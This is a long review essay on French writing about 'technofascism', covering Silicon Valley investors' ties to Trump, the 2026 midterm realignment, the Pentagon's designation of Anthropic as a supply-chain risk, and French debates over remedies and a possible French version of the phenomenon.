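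Yarvin imagined a "patchwork" of small territories run as companies, where residents would be customers and could leave for a better provider. Srinivasan's network state is a later version of this idea. Durand Folco gives two American examples. In 2023 Trump proposed a contest to build "Freedom Cities" on federal land, with private developers in charge. In May 2025 the residents of Boca Chica, a Texas village of about 300 people, mostly SpaceX employees, voted to make it a municipality called Starbase. Durand Folco thinks Musk wanted to get around environmental and planning rules while still collecting public subsidies.

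Neither Starbase nor Freedom Cities supports the claim that private states have begun to replace public ones. Starbase became a municipality through a vote under Texas law, and its status depends on that law. Freedom Cities would need the federal government to hand over the land. Both are closer to the old American company town than to secession. Starbase does give an employer a great deal of control over a local government, which is a good reason to worry about the people who live nearby.

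### Who runs the coalition?

Hadjadji and Tesquet argue that technology investors share power with other factions. They borrow the term Behemoth from Franz Neumann, who described Nazi Germany as a regime that looked unified but was full of competing factions and bureaucratic rivalries. Hitler managed how the factions coexisted, and the regime drew strength from their conflicts. Tesquet sees something similar around Trump, whom he describes as having no coherent ideology but an exceptional ability to generate political energy, which each faction tries to exploit.

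The factions have different aims. The technology owners hope that machines will help them overcome human limits, the religious right looks to God for salvation, and Trump's popular base wants national sovereignty and fewer foreign commitments. Vance tries to connect them, as does Katherine Boyle, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz who, according to Tesquet, presents venture capital as a way of bringing about God's kingdom on earth.

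When Tesquet explained the comparison, Missika remarked that this is true of all power. He had a point, since most presidents preside over rival factions. The comparison adds something only if the conflicts make Trump's government stronger, and Tesquet gave no example of one that did. In the same interview, Hadjadji and Tesquet said that the national conservatives and the "post-liberals", who reject liberal individualism, were the ones imposing their agenda. If those factions set the direction, the technofascists have a share of power and haven't taken it, contrary to the book's subtitle.

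Hadjadji and Tesquet think shared enemies are enough to hold the coalition together. They say all the factions oppose democratic institutions, international law and multilateralism, which justifies a tactical alliance to demolish them. Durand Folco disagrees, saying the coalition is more than a convenient deal between cynical elites and a populist, and couldn't exist without a common vision or a shared story. He uses Antonio Gramsci's term "historic bloc" for an alliance across classes held together by a common ideology.

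But Durand Folco describes two ideologies. Trump's populists are paleoconservatives, and the technology owners are neoreactionary accelerationists, who want to speed up capitalism and free it from democracy. He says the owners don't dream of closed borders or a glorious past, and in his conclusion he calls their support for Trump cynical. His description fits Hadjadji and Tesquet's theory better than his own.

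In *Cartographie des cyber-réacs*, Tamara Boussac reviews *Les Lumières sombres* (2026), in which the political theorist Arnaud Miranda treats neoreaction as the ideological source of Trump's second term. Miranda concedes that the monarchist coup never came and that Trump may be the only person able to unite the factions, but he still considers neoreaction a success because it is helping to reshape democratic politics. Boussac asks how anyone could measure this influence outside small financial and political circles. She cites the historian Lisa McGirr, who found that conservative ideas changed American politics once they had become part of people's everyday lives, first locally and then nationally. Boussac wants similar research on who reads the neoreactionaries and what those readers do with the ideas.

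Hadjadji and Tesquet could reply that a small circle is enough if the vice-president belongs to it. That is a fair answer for appointments and decrees, which need no popular movement. But it doesn't show that Yarvin's readers caused any particular decree, or how the circle could keep power when voters turn against the president.

### Belief or business

Hadjadji and Tesquet differ on how much ideology matters. Hadjadji emphasises commercial motives, saying that Thiel wants to advance the companies he has invested in, above all Palantir, and that Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft want a share of the defence budget. Tesquet gives more weight to belief, at least in Thiel's case. He says that Trump's national-conservative allies think Thiel can give their movement intellectual direction and keep it going whatever happens in elections.

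It's hard to choose between these views while belief and profit lead to the same policies. Sacks may have favoured light regulation because he distrusts the state or because he owned shares in the companies, and the policy would look the same either way. The two motives lead to different choices when loyalty to Trump starts to cost money.

Missika had proposed such a test in January 2026, predicting that if the midterms were fair and the Democrats won, the executives who had joined Trump out of pragmatism would adapt. Tesquet didn't really disagree, saying that conservatives such as Steve Bannon already suspected that people who had changed sides once would do it again. The Democrats then won both houses of Congress, as the law firm WilmerHale notes in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). They take control in January 2027.

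The executives did adapt, and some began before the vote. Five weeks before election day, Altman and Zuckerberg were still at the White House to endorse Trump's "Super Intelligence" agenda, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Raw Story's *Panicked phone calls fly from Trump's corporate allies after 'cardinal sin'* (2026) describes how, by 26 October, technology and defence companies were courting Democrats because they expected investigations. Passantino reports that Meta parted with Joel Kaplan, the Republican who had managed its relations with Trump's circle. The prediction-market company Kalshi dropped Donald Trump Jr. as an adviser and blamed his firm's investment in a competitor, but that investment dated from August. Musk told his followers on election day to vote Republican and deleted the post within hours.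 Two weeks later he announced, "I'm not MAGA", according to Barrow.

Karp changed his tone the most. He had given $1 million to Trump's political fund MAGA Inc. in 2024, according to Zhang's *Alex Karp Says Palantir Is “Progressive” Now, Months After Fascist Manifesto* (2026). After the midterms he told *Politico* that he was a lifelong Democrat and that Palantir's products were "essentially progressive". He also said that the Democrats had changed enough to win back his support in 2028, according to Political Wire's *The Tech Right Pivots Left* (2026). Hilden adds that Karp now thinks Trump's immigration policy "kinda went too far", and that Palantir hired Jon Tester, a former Democratic senator, ahead of possible congressional investigations. Palantir wouldn't need a former senator's help with Congress if it controlled the state.

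Missika's prediction has held up well so far, though most of the evidence is statements and personnel changes, which require little sacrifice. The executives haven't given up their government contracts, and they may reverse course if the Republicans recover. Thiel and Andreessen, whom Missika called the committed minority, don't appear in Passantino's account of the turn. Their absence fits the distinction Missika and Tesquet both draw, but it is weak evidence of their conviction.

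Karp's new politics are a problem for Hadjadji and Tesquet because they had described him as a hardliner who had finally shown himself. If they called these politics another disguise, they would be treating both loyalty and disloyalty to Trump as proof that a man is an ideologue, and nothing he did could count against their theory. Hadjadji's commercial explanation fits his case more easily. Karp praised the people who controlled federal contracts, and his praise changed when control of Congress did.

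The election also bears on the larger claim that technofascists have taken power. In November 2026, voters took Congress away from the president's party despite Musk's record spending. Trump remains in office with a great deal of executive power, and the new Congress may fail to restrain him. But the fascist regimes of the last century stopped their opponents from winning power through elections, and opponents could still do so in the United States.

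### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, is a harder case for the thesis. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026).

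The courts have disagreed. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under another law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that technology companies have captured the state, because the state punished a large technology company for trying to limit what the military could do. Hadjadji and Tesquet could reply that they accuse only a faction of the industry, and that a Behemoth is supposed to contain factions that attack each other. The case might even fit their reading of Schmitt, since the government named a domestic company as a danger. But this reply would work only if there were evidence that the investors close to Trump asked for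 the designation or shaped it. Without that evidence, the simpler explanation is that the Pentagon wanted full control of a tool it was buying.

The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Tesquet fears that Palantir has a similar hold over its customers, because it owns the method that makes their data useful. If the government applied the same reasoning to every supplier, it would have to treat Palantir's hold as a risk too. If it punishes only Anthropic, which asked for limits on surveillance and weapons, Tesquet's suspicion of favouritism becomes more plausible, but the officials who choose between the companies would still hold the power.

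## How French readers received the book, and the dispute over remedies

Full-length reviews of *Apocalypse Nerds* are hard to find. One national weekly printed a short notice, two podcasts and an online journal interviewed the authors, and a few writers cited the book in their own work. Most of these outlets and writers were sympathetic from the start, and they are too few to represent French critics in general.

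### Notices, podcasts and citations

Rémi Noyon recommended *Apocalypse Nerds* in *Le Nouvel Obs* on 4 December 2025, in two sentences at the end of a column mostly about Josephine Quinn's history of the ancient world. He called it a manual for understanding what the lords of tech have in their heads, and found it frightening but also very beautiful, a bit like the paintings of Hieronymus Bosch. He was praising the book's portraits of these men, and didn't mention its claim that they have taken power.

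The podcasters already accepted the book's argument. The hosts of Trench Tech wrote in their episode notes that technofascism was no longer a hypothesis. Ugo Palheta, who makes a fortnightly programme that studies fascism in order to fight it, interviewed Hadjadji and Tesquet for Spectre and called the book "important". He describes technofascism as a fraction of the bourgeoisie and a symptom of changes in capitalism, as well as a set of ideas. His view is closer to Hadjadji's emphasis on commercial interests than to Tesquet's emphasis on belief.

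AUBP, the Geneva bathing association, called the essay "hard-hitting" in the English notice for its event. The notice also listed Vance and Yarvin among the "visionary billionaires", though neither is a billionaire. Both this notice and the Montreuil bookshop's invitation were advertisements for talks. Durand Folco's citation carries more weight because he had nothing to sell. He names the book, along with one by Asma Mhalla, among recent works that deepened the concept of technofascism "on the academic level". That description is generous, since the book is an essay by two journalists.

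The online journal La Vie des idées published Boussac's full review of another book on these thinkers, Arnaud Miranda's *Les Lumières sombres*. Boussac begins with Thiel's visit to the Institut de France on 26 January 2026, after which French media called his speech "technofascist", among other things. By then the word was in ordinary use in France.

### Verdier's two reservations

The longest discussion of the book is the interview that Henri Verdier and Jean-Louis Missika published on 19 January 2026 in the online journal La Grande Conversation. Missika mostly questioned how many technology executives really believed in the project. Verdier admired the effort to trace where the ideas came from but had two reservations about the book.

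Verdier sometimes meets people who haven't opened the book because the word "fascism" on the cover makes them expect a militant tract. Hadjadji replied with her defence of using the word outside history departments. That addresses scholars who dispute the term, but Verdier had already granted that the authors chose it for precise reasons. He was worried about people who never read those reasons. They are probably the readers the authors most need to persuade, and neither author suggested a way to reach them.

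Hadjadji said that one reader, Fred Turner, an American historian of Silicon Valley, is glad to hear Europeans speak of techno-fascism because a European voice carries weight in the United States. But Tesquet added that he and Hadjadji had compared their views with Turner's and found that they converged, so Turner's approval is little evidence of how a sceptic would react to the word.

Verdier's other reservation was about the call to action, which takes up only the last two pages. He liked those pages but doubted that local solidarity and empathy were enough for a geopolitical struggle. Missika joked that the rest would be in the next book. Hadjadji conceded that she and Tesquet could have said more clearly that people should look past the metaphysics to what these men will leave behind. She listed ever larger data centres, limitless extraction of resources and privatised infrastructure,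 and said that resistance should start there.

Hadjadji's proposal to fight at building sites is more practical than empathy, but it is an odd match for a book whose argument runs through Maistre, Schmitt and the Antichrist. If she is right that ideology mostly hides commercial interests, a book about those interests might have led to her remedy more directly.

### Who owns AI, and what it uses up

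Verdier disagreed with Hadjadji about artificial intelligence. He said he avoids analyzing AI politically and prefers to focus on its owners, because the technology isn't the problem. Hadjadji objected that a handful of companies make most of it. Verdier replied that this was his point, because that outcome wasn't inevitable and there could have been open-source models, public research and public infrastructure instead.

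So they agree about who controls AI today but disagree about what to do next. Hadjadji doesn't want to stop researchers at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, or people trying to build local AI systems. She wants the left to oppose the current build-out much more openly, including the gigantic investments, the capture of resources and the data centres that push up electricity bills in American towns. She also thinks the left must give up the hope, which some Marxists held, that technology will emancipate people. She says that hope is obsolete under present conditions.

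Which of them is right depends on the harm. A publicly owned data centre would use as much electricity as a private one of the same size, so Verdier's remedy would not reduce consumption. Regnauld cites estimates by the Shift Project, a French think tank on energy and climate, that data centres in Europe used about 97 terawatt-hours in 2023 and could use 165 to 200 by 2030. A public owner could refuse to carry out surveillance, but the owner could also be a police ministry, which might want to do it. Household electricity bills depend largely on who pays for the new power lines and plants, and a regulator could make the companies pay without changing who owns them or stopping construction.

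Tesquet's view of Palantir supports Hadjadji's position in this case, because the politics he sees in the company's software would remain under a new owner. Verdier's position is more convincing for general-purpose models, which both a hospital and an army can use.

Nobody in the interview raised the possibility that AI systems might themselves become dangerous or escape human control. Hadjadji and Verdier discussed what people do with AI and what it costs to run. They came closest to the grander predictions about technology when Hadjadji said the book describes these men's "Promethean" visions as casting a collective spell. She wants the left to break it with a utopia of its own.

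Verdier asked, laughing, whether that meant a left-wing accelerationism, which would speed up technology to get beyond capitalism. Hadjadji had read some of its authors with scepticism, but she thought they were right that the left had lost its ability to imagine utopias. Missika's explanation was that the left had built its old utopia, the welfare state, and now spends most of its time defending it. Hadjadji, who has so far set out only what to oppose, said the task was to define what comes after capitalism and a concrete way of getting there. She admitted that few people were working on it.

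### Regnauld's answer

Regnauld, a sociologist and co-founder of the technology-critical association Le Mouton Numérique, published *La sommation technologique* in September 2026. He cites *Apocalypse Nerds* for the term "technofascism" but devotes far more space to remedies than it does. The last of his book's three parts, on the democratic control of technology, begins on page 139 of 208.

Regnauld welcomes local protests against data centres but thinks they fall short unless they also challenge the decisions that make the buildings necessary. He compares them with the campaigns against France's huge farm reservoirs, where protesters could occupy the site. Digital infrastructure also takes up land, but it is scattered and harder to target politically. A group set up to oppose data centres counted about fifteen local disputes in France in December 2025, while the Green-led city government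 of Bordeaux was backing an enormous data centre.

Regnauld is harder on left accelerationism than Hadjadji is. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, who wrote its manifesto, wanted to take over capitalism's technology and free it from the profit motive. Regnauld says the idea never had enough popular support and that the far right has since taken over the word "accelerationism". He also criticises campaigners who treat a halt or a moratorium on AI as the only solution, because they don't challenge the economic order that funds it. He notes that the French are among the world's most active users of generative AI, and says critics who still argue that it doesn't work are no longer relevant.

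Regnauld proposes cutting back some technologies and deciding publicly what the rest are for. Unions would bargain over technology at work, and public services and local authorities would lead discussions about what people need. There would be a right not to digitise some activities and a right to reverse the digitisation of others. The infrastructure would come under social ownership and democratic control. This is close to Verdier's concern with who owns the technology, but Regnauld doesn't share Verdier's view that the technology is otherwise fine.

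But a democratic decision can also favour a data centre. Voters in Bordeaux elected ecologists, who supported the one proposed there. Regnauld could reply that they had little real choice, since he describes such cities as fatalistic about AI, and that he wants stronger institutions so that cities do have a choice. Even if he is right, his remedy would take a long time, and the companies are already building.

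Part of his book criticizes his own side. According to *Un technofascisme à la française* (2026), Hors Série's page for a filmed interview with him, he rejects both the wholesale refusal of technology and a reactionary ecology that accuses women and queer people of complicity with it. Chatonsky similarly argues in *Du technofascisme au vectofascisme* that treating modern technology as inherently harmful leads only to nostalgic withdrawal. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to Hadjadji, because she would leave public researchers and small local systems alone.

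Two historians, Allier and Lapière-Bourrély (2026), soon answered Regnauld in *Qu'est-ce que la technocritique ?*, a long reply published on 29 October in Terrestres, a journal of radical ecology. They went back to the foundations of technocriticism and stressed the material side of technology. They seem fairly close to Hadjadji on this point, so the dispute over remedies isn't simply between her camp and Regnauld's.

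### A French version?

Regnauld also thinks the attention Europeans give to Trump, Musk and Thiel has a perverse effect, because it suggests that the problem comes from abroad. He is criticising the European debate in general, not *Apocalypse Nerds* in particular. In his view, the same temptation is taking root in France, with supporters from the "extreme centre" to the far right.

His examples vary in strength. Citing an investigation by the news site Disclose, he writes that French police already have facial recognition on their phones and use it illegally, which is a serious charge about state power. He also notes that Gabriel Attal, then prime minister, used the word "simplification" twenty-four times in a 2024 speech on bringing AI into the administration. That is poor evidence of anything reactionary, since many governments promise simpler paperwork.

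Hors Série's examples include the businessman Pierre-Édouard Stérin, the essayists Laurent Alexandre and Olivier Babeau, and promoters of "digital sovereignty", the idea that France should have its own technology industry. Including the last group matters for the dispute with Verdier, because it implies that replacing American owners with French ones would solve little. A subscriber commented under the page that nuclear technology is "intrinsically fascist" and that French technofascism began with the reactors of the 1970s. This makes "technofascism" too broad to identify any particular group of people, since it would cover both reactors and Stérin's networks.

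Hadjadji and Tesquet focus on fewer people. Tesquet says Sarah Knafo, of Éric Zemmour's party Reconquête, imitates American strategies so crudely that it is "almost cosplay". Such efforts used to lack money, allies and international credibility, but he thinks this is changing. He expects campaigns like Musk's for the AfD to present French politicians as natural and modern choices, and cites American statements about Marine Le Pen's trial as an early sign.

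Hadjadji considers France's rules on political money an important brake, since nobody there can give a candidate unlimited funds. Tesquet applies this to Stérin, who likes to see himself as a French Peter Thiel. French law forbids private backers to fund politics directly on the scale of Thiel's support for Vance. Stérin's project, Périclès, therefore works indirectly, through ideological training, networks, and cultural and media influence. Tesquet thinks the law slows this strategy but doesn't stop it.

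Verdier named three safeguards: limits on campaign money, rules on political advertising and the European data-protection law. He warned that all of them could give way. During the 2020 Democratic primaries he had visited Michael Bloomberg's headquarters and found 54 tables, one for each state and four for particular groups of voters. Staff at each table wrote targeted messages every day, using a database with more than 200 pieces of information on every American voter. Verdier was impressed that this alone won Bloomberg 18% of the vote on the main primary day. But Bloomberg lost the nomination, which also suggests that money and data aren't always enough to win, even where the law allows their use.

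Missika pointed to broadcasting as another route. He thinks French broadcasting now resembles American broadcasting fifteen years ago, with the channel CNews as the counterpart to Fox News. Campaign-finance law does little about this, because a rich person who can't fund a candidate can still own a television station.

Miranda is more doubtful that the ideas will spread in France. According to Boussac, he finds French translations of the neoreactionaries only in a few outlets, such as the blog RAGE Culture and the publishing house of the far-right writer Julien Rochedy. He sees no real spread into the political parties and considers French political culture unreceptive to libertarian thought. Regnauld's evidence of police surveillance doesn't contradict this, since a strong state can buy facial recognition without being influenced by Yarvin. He also describes a new authoritarian libertarianism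 among French investors, which would fit Tesquet's definition much better, but so far those investors have nothing like Thiel's access to a government.

The 2027 French presidential election will test some of these claims. If Tesquet is right, American technology owners will openly promote French candidates during the campaign, and Stérin's networks will matter more than his donations. Saliou (2026), in *Critiquer le technofascisme et la technocritique avec Irénée Régnauld*, presented her interview for the technology site Next as a guide to who is who in the campaign's arguments about technology.
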